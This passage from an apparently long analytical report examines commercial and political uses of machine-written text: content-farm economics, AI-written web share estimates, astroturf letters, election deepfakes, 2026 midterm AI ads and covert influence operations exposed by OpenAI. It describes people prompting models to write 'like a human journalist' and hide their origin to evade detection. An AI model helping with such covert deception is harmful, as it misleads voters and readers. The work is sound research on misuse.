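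The farm then has to attract visitors through search engines or social media, or buy traffic from other sites. When a visitor opens a page, code from an advertising company such as Google offers the page's advertising spaces for sale. Advertisers' software bids for them in an automated auction, usually based on what it can infer about the visitor. The winning advertisement appears, and the site receives part of the price. The advertiser has paid to reach a kind of person and may never learn which website that person was reading. Each AutoBait slide could hold eight advertisements, and new advertisements replaced them every few seconds.

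The profit from one page is

$$v\left(\frac{a\,r}{1000} - t\right) - c$$

where $v$ is the number of visits, $a$ the number of advertisements shown per visit, $r$ the site's income per thousand advertisements, $t$ the cost of attracting a visitor and $c$ the cost of making the page. Suppose that a visitor sees 40 advertisements, that the site earns $1 per thousand and that attracting the visitor costs three cents. Each visit then leaves one cent. An AutoBait article recovers its $2.24 after 224 visits, but an article for which a writer charges $200 needs 20,000.

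A language model therefore makes it profitable to publish for very small audiences. But if attracting a visitor costs four cents or more, the page loses money even when the writing is free, as the sceptics' argument about distribution implies.

*DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the wider web and found many sites with motives similar to AutoBait's. It identified sites made up mostly of machine-written prose and compared them with other sites. Of the machine-written sites, 79.6% had a clear financial incentive, against 59.9% of the others. This broad category includes plumbers and clinics that used a language model to fill out their own websites. The machine-written sites were also less likely to ask readers to subscribe or donate (3.1% vs. 8.6%), which suggests that many of them depend on one-time visitors.

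### The brands that pay

*Funding the Next Generation of Content Farms* (Brewster, Fishman and Xu, 2023) reported that NewsGuard analysts in four countries found 393 advertisements from 141 major brands on 55 of the 217 such sites then on NewsGuard's list. They found the advertisements in May and June 2023. Google had served 356 of the advertisements, or 91%, although its rules forbade advertisements on pages with "spammy automatically-generated content".

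These pages were easy to recognise because each of the 393 advertisements appeared beside an article containing a chatbot's error message. One site published about 8,600 articles in a week, or about 1,200 a day, compared with about 150 a day at The New York Times. Google later removed advertisements from many of the sites that reporters had pointed out, according to MIT Technology Review's *Junk websites filled with AI-generated text are pulling in money*.

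The count of 141 brands is a minimum, because the analysts saw only the advertisements that the auctions selected for them and left out companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. In March 2026 NewsGuard repeated the figure and added a newer example. A site called News 24 had falsely reported in October 2025 that Coca-Cola, which does not sponsor the Super Bowl, had threatened to stop sponsoring it. Advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and other large companies ran beside the story.

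The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body, measures the share of its participants' automated advertising budgets that goes to "made-for-advertising" sites. In 2023 the ANA estimated that advertisers spent $13 billion a year on these sites, according to MediaPost's *Study Finds AI News Sites Proliferating, Underwritten By Blue-Chip Advertisers*. The share was then about 15%. The ANA reported that it had fallen to a median of 0.8% by the second quarter of 2025, and that November the ANA (2025) announced a further fall to 0.39% in the third quarter.

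While machine-written pages multiplied, spending on these sites collapsed, most likely because advertisers became more selective. By late 2025 the participants made 82% of their automated ad purchases through private marketplaces, which admit only chosen buyers and sellers.

These figures are an imperfect measure of machine-written advertising because they include made-for-advertising sites with human writers, and companies that join a programme to track waste are probably more careful than the rest. Some participants still spent up to 28.7% of their budgets on such sites in the second quarter of 2025, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. The overall share rose to 1.1% in early 2026, and the *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* named "AI slop", cheap machine-made material, as a growing part of the problem.

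### Reviews by people who did not exist

The best-known case of deceptive commercial articles involved Sports Illustrated. In November 2023 the website Futurism reported that the magazine had published product reviews under the names of authors who seemed not to exist. Futurism found the portrait of one, Drew Ortiz, on a website that sells AI-generated faces, PBS reported. The magazine's site sometimes replaced one such author with another and put the new name on the old articles without telling readers, according to TheWrap.

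The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, said it had licensed the reviews from an outside company, AdVon Commerce. The reviews looked like the magazine's own advice and directed readers towards products, but they were not strictly sponsored content, because no advertiser had paid for them as such.

The evidence that the authors were fake was strong, because AdVon did not deny that the names were invented or that a machine had made the portraits. The evidence that AI had written the text was weaker. An anonymous source told Futurism that it was "absolutely AI-generated", but AdVon insisted that people had written it. In a statement quoted by Poynter, the Arena Group also said that the report of AI-generated articles was inaccurate.

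The union of Sports Illustrated's journalists condemned the reviews, and the Arena Group ended its partnership with AdVon. The scandal showed that a respected magazine would publish commercial articles under the names of invented people. It is weaker evidence for the prediction that GPT-3 would spread advertising, because the reports established more firmly that a machine had produced the writers' faces than that one had written the articles.

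More recent cases provide better evidence of machine writing. He and colleagues found 18 sites that shared one Google advertising account and had together published over 290,000 posts. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Their method mislabels about one in 800 human-written sites as machine-written, so it is very unlikely to be wrong about all 18. An ordinary magazine could not produce tens of thousands of articles about eggs or find readers for them.

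He and his colleagues also found 32 nearly identical sites that carried no advertisements. Their articles linked to sites that pay a Russian network called SAPE to raise their search rankings. This is an unusual kind of sponsored content because the links are meant to influence search engine software, and nobody has to read the articles.

### How many new articles a machine writes

The most widely quoted estimate comes from *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, published by the marketing agency Graphite in October 2025. Graphite randomly sampled English-language articles from the Common Crawl archive that were at least 100 words long and dated from January 2020 to May 2025. The version now online gives the sample size as 43,000 articles, fewer than the 65,000 in earlier press accounts. Graphite ran each article through a detector from the company Surfer in chunks of 500 words,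 and counted the article as AI-generated if the detector classified more than half of it as machine-written.

Graphite measured false alarms by running the detector on 15,894 articles from before ChatGPT's release, and it flagged 4.2% of them. The detector missed 0.6% of the 6,009 articles that the researchers generated with GPT-4o. The machine-written share of new articles reached 39% within a year of ChatGPT's release and passed half in November 2024.

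Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* updated the estimate with 55,400 articles and three detectors. The share was 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later, so it had stopped growing. With false alarms averaging 1.7% and misses 1.1%, the true share $p$ for early 2026 is

$$p = \frac{0.499 - 0.017}{0.989 - 0.017} \approx 0.496$$

The correction for false positives is tiny because machine-written articles are now so common. In Hanley and Durumeric's study of early 2023, false positives could account for most of the articles the detector flagged.

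Missed machine-written articles are a greater concern, because Graphite tested the detectors on articles generated from simple prompts. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in 2026 that three commercial detectors caught almost all such text but missed 10% to 18% of passages in which a model imitated a particular author. If the detectors Graphite used missed 15% of the machine-written articles in its sample, the true share would be about 58%.

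Graphite's sample is biased, so its figure of half of new articles cannot be applied to all new writing. Graphite included only pages with a hidden label that marks them as articles for search engines, and publishers who want search traffic are more likely to add that label. The Pew Research Center, describing its own method, notes that the archive also underrepresents paywalled pages.

Other studies of the same archive count different things. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew study, examined 490,000 English pages. The table compares its results with those of the other studies.

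| Study | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles that are mostly machine-written, early 2026 | 50% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages from after ChatGPT's release with significant signs of AI, July 2026 | over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | All English-only pages with text that AI wrote or edited, August 2026 | 33% |
| He and colleagues | English-language sites, first archived in early 2026, that are mostly machine-written | 21% |
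| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages with significant signs of AI, July 2026 | 10% |

Much of the variation depends on whether new or existing pages were measured, since most old pages predate ChatGPT. Page age does not explain why Visokay and colleagues found more than three times as much AI text as Bestvater and colleagues, since both figures cover English pages of all ages. Visokay and colleagues corrected for text that the detectors missed and excluded very short pages, which would raise their figure, but the gap is too large to treat either number as precise.

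The figure from He and colleagues is a minimum. In September 2026 their method detected none of 67 new sites made with the website builder Wix, although it had detected nearly all those from 2025. A commercial detector caught all 67, but using it for the whole survey would have cost over 300 times as much.

The studies found that AI text is most common where people are most likely to be selling something. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5% of .com pages, compared with 5.8% of .gov pages and 6.1% of .edu pages. Differences in language, length and links explain only a small part of this gap. Bestvater and colleagues found rates of about 10% on .com pages and 1% on .gov and .edu pages.

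### Search results and the new rules

A content farm that relies on search traffic earns little if its pages rank too low for anyone to see. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. About 14% of the articles were AI-generated, but only 7% of those ranked first were. Correcting for false alarms by the detector, Surfer, lowers the 14% to about 10%. Of the articles cited by ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, 18% were AI-generated.

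Graphite concluded that machine-written articles perform badly in search, and suggested that this is why their share of new articles stopped growing. The comparison is not quite fair, because search results include many articles from before ChatGPT. If 40% of the listed articles were newer than ChatGPT and machines had written half of those, 20% of the results would be machine-written without any disadvantage in ranking. The gap to explain would then be between 20% and 14%, rather than 50% and 14%. Older pages have also had more time to collect links, which help them rank higher.

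A study by He and colleagues found that mostly machine-written sites ranked almost as high as other sites on Microsoft's search engine Bing. In 2025, the researchers searched for the titles of 10,000 how-to articles. For 44% of the searches, the first ten results included at least one mostly machine-written site. The median rank of these sites was 12, compared with 11 for the others.

Google changed its rules in March 2024. *SlopShape* (2026) explains that the policy on "scaled content abuse" lets Google penalise pages mass-produced mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people, machines or both made them. A useful machine-written page can therefore comply.

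Graphite's figures are the closest thing to an outside check on the policy. Graphite found that 12% of articles in Google's results were AI-generated in May 2024 and 14% a year later, but it used different detectors in the two years, and both measurements came after the policy began. The figures show that AI-generated articles did not come to dominate Google's results in that year, but they cannot show whether the policy prevented it. A proper test would compare saved results for the same searches from before and after March 2024, using one detector throughout.

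In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake consumer reviews, including AI-generated ones attributed to people who do not exist. Like Google's policy, it also applies to human writing. To measure the rule's effect, researchers would need to compare the share of fake reviews on the same shopping sites before and after it took effect, ideally using a country without such a rule as a control. The number of prosecutions would be a poor measure because most fake reviewers are never caught.

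### Commercial and political use compared

On the open web, commercial use has almost certainly outgrown political use. NewsGuard linked about 12% of the AI content farms on its list to one pro-Russian operation. The list covers only sites that look like news, where propaganda is most likely to appear. The political share must be much smaller among all machine-written sites, which include recipe collections and plumbers' blogs.

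The comparison is harder outside the web. Social media posts and private messages carry much of the political material, but archives such as Common Crawl contain few of the posts and none of the messages. Copy.ai's user count and Jasper's revenue also cannot be compared with the number of propaganda accounts, because a customer may write one product description while an account may publish thousands of posts.

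A fair comparison would start with a random sample of machine-written texts from both websites and social media. Researchers would record who paid for each text, its purpose and how many people saw it. Advertising texts could outnumber political ones but still get fewer views. For example, a political post with 50,000 views would have five times as many as 1,000 advertising pages with ten views each.

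## Election campaigns and other political uses

Candidates, parties and lobbyists can use machine-written text openly, as when a consultant drafts a fundraising email with a chatbot, or deceptively, as when a lobbyist uses one to fake letters from voters. Researchers tested the deceptive use first.

### Letters to state legislators

Politicians treat letters from voters as a sign of public opinion, partly because writing one takes effort. Astroturfing exploits this by making an organised campaign look spontaneous. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tried using GPT-3 for this purpose. Kreps had earlier tested GPT-2's news stories. They explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that students first wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes.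 Blackwood (2023), in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, reports that the researchers gave GPT-3 twelve letters as examples, one for each side of each issue, and generated 100 new ones per side. They then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 US state legislators.

The legislators' offices answered 17.3% of the students' letters and 15.4% of GPT-3's. A lobbyist using GPT-3 would have to send about 12% more letters to get the same number of answers, which is no obstacle because extra emails cost almost nothing. Answer rates were nearly identical on gun control and health care. GPT-3's letters did better on education, but chance could explain the difference. Their answer rate was about four percentage points lower than the students' on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

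The results for single issues are less precise than the overall result. If the researchers divided the emails evenly, each issue had about 2,700 letters of each kind, and the 95% margin of error on the difference in answer rates is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.164 \times 0.836}{2700}} = 0.020$$

or two percentage points either way. That is as large as the overall gap, so GPT-3 may have had a small disadvantage on gun control and health care too.

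The students' letters were also an easy standard to match, because hardly any of the students can have been writing to their own representatives. Some legislators said afterwards that they recognise fake letters by the lack of local detail, and some represent districts so small that an unfamiliar name is enough. Letters from real constituents might have done better than either the students' or GPT-3's. GPT-3 also made mistakes that an attentive reader could catch, such as a letter in which "Rebecca Johnson" introduced herself as a single father.

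Astroturfers could produce large amounts of text without a language model. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, received 21.7 million comments on its plan to change the rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Kreps and Kriner write that an organised campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million of them, and one student who supported it submitted 7 million with a script. The manipulation was easy to detect because only 6% of the comments were unique and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total. A language model would have removed that clue by wording every comment differently.

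DemocracySpot's *Underestimated effects of AI on democracy, and a gloomy scenario* describes a US executive order that told a White House office to consider guidance or tools for dealing with mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. There is little evidence of actual use, though. The clearest case is still the student who, for a study he was running, submitted GPT-2's comments about Idaho's Medicaid programme to a federal website in 2019.

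Machine-written letters could do harm even if they are rare. Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to rely more on polls and town meetings and less on the volume of mail, which would also reduce the influence of letters from real voters. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) set out to study such indirect effects on political attitudes and behaviour in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*.

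### The 78 deepfakes of 2024

By 2024 campaigns could also generate convincing voices, pictures and video, and much of the public concern had shifted to these. WIRED compiled a list of 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They had argued a year earlier that creating disinformation costs far less than distributing it.

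They judged that 39 of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. Four of the others were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 deceptive cases among the 74 political ones. Most of the campaign uses they found were attempts to improve ordinary material, for example by translating a speech. A Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages to voters and openly used a clone of his voice to read them out.

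For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that hiring a video editor, voice actor or Photoshop expert to make something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. The best-known case was a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to the fact-checkers at PolitiFact. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, so the money he saved by not hiring an impersonator hardly mattered.

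AI might matter most for producing many fakes, which an estimate of the cost of a single fake leaves out. Making 1,000 recordings, each for a different group of voters, would cost $300,000 without AI, at $300 each, compared with $1,000 at the magician's price of $1 each. A voice actor might give a discount for bulk work, but the gap would still be large.

WIRED's list also contains only what somebody noticed. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter raised the problem of AI content that nobody recognises. Kapoor and Narayanan had acknowledged that the low total might mean either that deepfakes were rare or that many were missing, and pointed to a German Marshall Fund list with a similarly modest 133 entries. But the two lists could both have missed the same cases. *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that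 its team had to look through Meta's and Google's political advertisements by hand for a small line reading "digitally created", because the companies left the AI labels out of the searchable data. The team found 71 examples.

Lists of AI's political uses are probably least complete for text, because a machine-written leaflet looks like any other leaflet, whereas a politician can deny having made a recorded speech.

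Kapoor and Narayanan also compared AI-generated items with other kinds of fakes. The News Literacy Project, which collected misinformation about the US election made with or without AI, found seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, as AI-generated items. The security researcher Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven two of the main false stories in the last weeks of the campaign, about people eating pets and about the government's hurricane relief.

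### Obvious and hidden uses

Daepp and colleagues object that such lists group harmless uses with malicious ones. Based on their 55 interviews in Taiwan and India, they instead classified portrayals of candidates by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden, and whether the portrayal was promotional or derogatory.

| | Obvious | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional | "Soft fakes", such as India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, placed in a video of a dancing rapper | "Auth fakes", which the candidate has authorised, such as a speech dubbed into another language |
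| Derogatory | "Deep roasts", such as two opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deepfakes", such as a speech altered to include controversial statements |

This makes "deepfake" a much narrower term than it is in Kapoor and Narayanan's title. The table has no obvious place for a forged endorsement, which flatters the candidate but deceives the voter. Donald Trump, for example, used pictures to suggest that Taylor Swift supported him.

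Several Indian creators explained why they made their use of AI obvious. The political consultant Ritwick Shrivastav deliberately made an image of a candidate "more cartoony", and said that people who understood its message did not care whether it was real. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI company, decided to put a visible watermark on his work after a deepfake of a film actress dominated the news and the prime minister called for a ban. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a social media marketing firm, said that nobody in his small industry would hire him again if he were caught doing something shady. Making users even slightly traceable also seemed to matter, since Indian fact-checkers saw fewer ElevenLabs voice clones after the company began charging $1 a month, which tied users to their payment accounts.

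A cartoonish picture can work even if everyone knows that AI made it, but creators could be less open about using AI for text, because a caption might need to look like an ordinary supporter's opinion. One influencer described using ChatGPT to vary the captions on posts meant to make a hashtag trend, since identical captions would have shown fact-checkers that somebody was paying for the campaign. People still did the posting because their labour was cheap.

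Daepp and colleagues' evidence about creators' motives comes only from India, where they interviewed creators. In Taiwan they interviewed fact-checkers, officials and others who monitor or counter manipulation. The creators also had reason to exaggerate their scruples, though the influencer's account suggests that some spoke frankly.

### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns were less cautious two years later. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University, published its first count of AI advertisements in May 2026, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and a second in September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The group covers television, streaming and online ads, which it finds through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own staff's viewing. It includes an ad if AI made or enhanced any part of it. Its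 spending figures come from the company AdImpact's estimates of what sponsors paid to run each ad. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) and *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported the October count.

| Count | Ads | Spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer | Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors |
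|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 70% |
| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% | 80% |
| October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million | 27% | 81% |

After the vote, Deck (2026) reported a higher spending total in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* and attributed 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. Deck put the total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, which is consistent with the Wesleyan group's figure of less than $50,000 for that year. The item briefly summarizes a Poynter story and gives no counting method.

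Some of the growth during 2026 comes from better counting. In May the group's staff had only just begun checking ads themselves, so they relied heavily on disclaimers and news reports and caught mainly obvious deepfakes. They were therefore more likely to find labelled ads, which probably explains part of the fall in the share with a disclaimer. The group may also have missed ads in 2024. But even if campaigns spent $5 million that year, 100 times what the group detected, the 2026 total was still 37 times as large.

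Most of the $187 million was spent on showing the ads, not on using AI. The October figures average about $620,000 per ad. Republicans told Axios that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). In a hypothetical case where AI cut an ad's production cost from $20,000 to $2,000, the saving would be about 3% of the average amount paid to show an ad. Campaigns still had to pay to reach an audience, as the sceptics' argument about distribution implies. The total also includes the full amount spent on an ad with a single AI-generated shot of a handshake. In May, the ads the group had identified accounted for about 1% of the nearly $2 billion spent on advertising in congressional and governors' races.

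Several AI ads targeted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. In March, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee showed an AI-generated Talarico reading social media posts he had actually written. The words "AI-generated" appeared in a corner in easy-to-miss type, according to The Express Tribune (2026). An outside group, Citizens for Sanity, paid six figures for a campaign in which a fake Talarico sang a parody in a dress, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an ad in which a fake Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender.

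The song is a "deep roast" in Daepp and colleagues' terms, but the March ad is harder to classify because it combined real words with fake footage and viewers could easily miss the label. The Washington Examiner reported that by June, American campaigns were using AI almost exclusively to attack opponents. Many of the Indian portrayals, by contrast, were flattering.

Fear for their reputations seems to have restrained American campaigns less than it restrained Indian creators. In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95% of likely voters considered it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, but campaigns made such videos anyway. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, thinks Republicans used AI more because their voters view it more favourably. No federal rule requires AI disclaimers in political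 ads, and only 30 states have some requirement. The lack of a disclaimer on more than 70% of the ads therefore doesn't prove that their sponsors broke the law or meant to deceive anyone.

These counts don't measure whether the ads changed votes. Ridout warned that voters may absorb a false claim even when they recognise the video as AI-generated, or may stop believing anything. Both predictions are plausible, but to test them, researchers would need to compare voters who saw the ads with similar voters who did not.

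### Text behind the videos

The $187 million is weak evidence for the July 2020 forecast, even though the ads are political. The forecast was about text, and models that generate video are a different technology.

Greenwood cites better evidence, a 2026 survey in which 83% of political professionals used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. Nearly half used them several times a day. Greenwood says they use AI to draft ad scripts, write fundraising emails, produce voiceovers and analyse data, among other tasks. Candidates also use AI to personalise messages to voters, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*.

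The survey does not separate text from other uses, and consultants who like AI may have been more willing to answer. But even if only half of those weekly users wrote text with it, they would make up about two in five respondents. So the prediction that people would use machine-written text in politics has almost certainly come true on a wide scale.

AI-generated video probably attracts more spending and public attention than AI-generated text, but there may well be more pieces of text. A single campaign can send more than 220 emails in an election year and does not have to disclose how it wrote them. Researchers have counted the videos because ads are public and sometimes labeled, but those totals are a poor guide to how much campaign text AI wrote.

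Impersonation, the forecast's other prediction, shifted more clearly to sound and pictures. The Biden call and Paxton's ad both attributed invented words to a real politician. AI supplied the voice or the face, but a person could easily have written the words. The street magician was closer to the forecast's "talented amateurs" than the sponsors of the midterm ads were, since those included party committees, candidates and well-funded outside groups, but he was working for a political consultant.

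## Covert influence operations: what they use it for and whom they reach

People who run influence operations hide who they are, unlike party committees and their consultants, who usually sign their advertisements. Outsiders therefore learn how these operations use language models mainly when an AI company closes their accounts and describes what they typed. OpenAI published its first report of this kind on 30 May 2024 and had exposed 30 covert operations by October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Many of OpenAI's reports include a rating on the Breakout Scale.

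### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, who later became an investigator at OpenAI, published this scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It ranks an operation by how far its material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it.

1. The material stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on any of them.
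3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media outside the social networks pick it up.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

For example, a forged letter that circulates in a single Facebook group is at step 1. It reaches step 3 if other Facebook groups and X users share it, step 4 if a newspaper reports it as genuine, and step 5 if a senator quotes it. The letter reaches step 6 if the government cancels a contract because of it.

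The scale does not measure how many people read an operation's content or what they believe. In February 2026 OpenAI gave a higher rating to an operation whose Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions than to one with a post on X that had over 150,000 views. The first had placed a few articles on regional news sites, which is enough for step 4.

### OpenAI's ratings since 2024

None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). OpenAI said its services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024) reported that the company had not yet seen novel attacks. The table lists these five operations and a selection of later cases.

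| Published | Operation | Origin | Use of the model | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations, including Doppelganger, Spamouflage, IUVM and STOIC | Russia (two), China, Iran, Israel | Posts, comments, articles, translation, correcting code | 2 or below |
| October 2024 | Stop News | Russia | Material for supposed news outlets | 3 |
| October 2025 | Nine-emdash Line | China | Comments | 2 |
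| February 2026 | Fish Food | Probably Russia | Posts, comments, translation, business proposals | Top end of 3 |
| February 2026 | No Bell | Probably Russia | Articles, posts | Low end of 4 |
| February 2026 | Trolling Stone | Several countries, including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay | Articles, translation, comments | Low end of 4 |
| February 2026 | "Cyber special operations" | China | Editing status reports | No rating |
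| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon | China | Comments, images, code, work reports | No separate rating |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | China | Comments, cartoons, work reports | 1 |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia | Promotional posts and replies | Low end of 3 |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark | Russia | Mostly internal reports | 5 |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines | Iran | Articles, letters to editors, comments | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

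Stop News shows how unreliable a single rating can be. OpenAI gave it a 3 largely because it appeared to have "information partnerships" with other organisations. But by August 2025, its main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its videos did better, with one reaching 63,300 views, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had re-shared them or the media had cited them.

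All the operations rated 4 or above had material in news outlets. OpenAI concluded that such operations tend to reach further than those relying on fake social media accounts. This is partly true by definition, because operations get a 4 on the scale for getting into the mainstream media. Page views for the planted articles would show whether these operations also had more readers.

### What operators ask the model to do

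Operators often ask AI models for short comments, which usually draw little response. In the Nine-emdash Line operation, OpenAI found that the only replies to a post often came from the operation's other accounts. The operators of Sneer Review, a Chinese operation that OpenAI exposed in June 2025, generated both posts and the replies to them. GBH (2025) reported that they also generated critical comments about a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party, then an article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash.

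Trolling Stone worked in much the same way. It defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom Argentine authorities had arrested as an alleged cult leader. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how one set of users generated articles and another generated comments about them. Each fake account had written instructions to post 20 times a day. When the Argentine edition of Rolling Stone called Rudnev an "extravagant guru", the operation left complaints under the magazine's posts about music. OpenAI thought the activity was designed to create the appearance of engagement rather than to achieve it. A contractor would have good reason to do this if its client counted posts.

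Articles take operators more effort. The No Bell user received edits and detailed feedback in Russian from a manager. The user also asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and sometimes to avoid em-dashes, which many readers associate with chatbots. On one Ghanaian news site, someone removed the dashes from a finished article and left a garbled sentence.

Translation is often part of the same request. Fish Food's users typically wrote prompts in Russian and received text in English or Spanish. The operators behind the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts in Israel, told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. But an article on the institute's website called Germany's former government, known as the traffic-light coalition after its parties' colours, "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light.

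The institute's website also published copied articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked were copies, some under the wrong author's name. An article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. By 2026, language models had made plagiarism unnecessary for propagandists, as DiResta had predicted. These operators had access to ChatGPT but still copied, perhaps because real academic work made their institute look more respectable than generated articles would have.

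Influence operations also use AI to create personas. Data Center Bandwagon's operators posed as Americans worried about electricity bills. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, in messages urging a YouTuber to criticise American life. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes this as an apparently new tactic. The operators, who probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients, also asked for code to automate logins on several platforms.

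Many operators also use ChatGPT for internal paperwork. The operators of Sneer Review had it write a performance review describing how they had set up the operation, and their accounts behaved much as the review described. Investigators learn more from such documents, which reach no audience, than from the propaganda.

### One user's account of a Chinese programme

Most of what OpenAI published about China's "cyber special operations" came from such paperwork, submitted by a single user. This person, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to polish periodic reports on campaigns against dissidents and foreign critics. One report claimed that 300 operators worked in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The reports described thousands of fake accounts, more than 100 tactics and the use of open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on the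 teams' own computers.

In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help with a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. One of the plan's six parts involved sending complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help and followed most of the plan.

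OpenAI could check parts of this account. It found a rare hashtag from the report, meaning "right-wing symbiont", on the blogging service Blogspot, the Japanese art site Pixiv and X from late October. The most-viewed meme it found on Pixiv had 108 views, and no related YouTube video had more than four. The user also described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and journalists had reported such a hoax in 2023.

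These matches show that the user knew about real campaigns, but they do not confirm the number of staff or which models the teams used. People who report to superiors have a reason to exaggerate. But according to the user, fewer than 150 of the unit's more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms received over 300 shares or comments, a figure that is easier to believe because it is unflattering.

If the staffing figures are roughly right, this programme used language models alongside a large workforce rather than replacing it. The reports do not show how many people the same work needed before it used the models.

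### Six posts from one batch

The Fish Food operation gives more direct evidence of what determines an audience. OpenAI linked the users behind it to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. They generated material for Rybar's own accounts and batches of English comments. The comments appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar, and OpenAI could not establish how they got there. Some of these accounts also posted text that OpenAI's models had not written.

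One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the tweets.

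The sceptics' argument about distribution predicts this result. All six tweets cost the same to write, and the difference in audience came from something the prompt did not supply. But followers do not explain everything. If views had been proportional to followers, the larger account would have received about

$$57 \times \frac{600{,}000}{827} \approx 41{,}000$$

views, and it received more than three and a half times that many. The wording of the tweet, the time of posting, X's recommendations or paid promotion could each have made up the difference.

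The comparison has several weaknesses. It covers one batch of tweets that OpenAI selected, and nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random. If the operators gave the best tweet to the biggest account, the effect of the wording couldn't be separated from the effect of the account's size. OpenAI also counted the followers on 26 January 2026, not when the tweets appeared. The comparison includes no human-written tweets, so it can't show whether the same accounts would have done better or worse with a paid writer. To find out, a platform could compare each tweet's views with that account's usual number, over hundreds of batches that include human-written tweets.

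Generated text may still have helped, because one prompt produced different wording for six accounts. An operator with many popular accounts can use that variety, but one with only small accounts gets 57 views per tweet.

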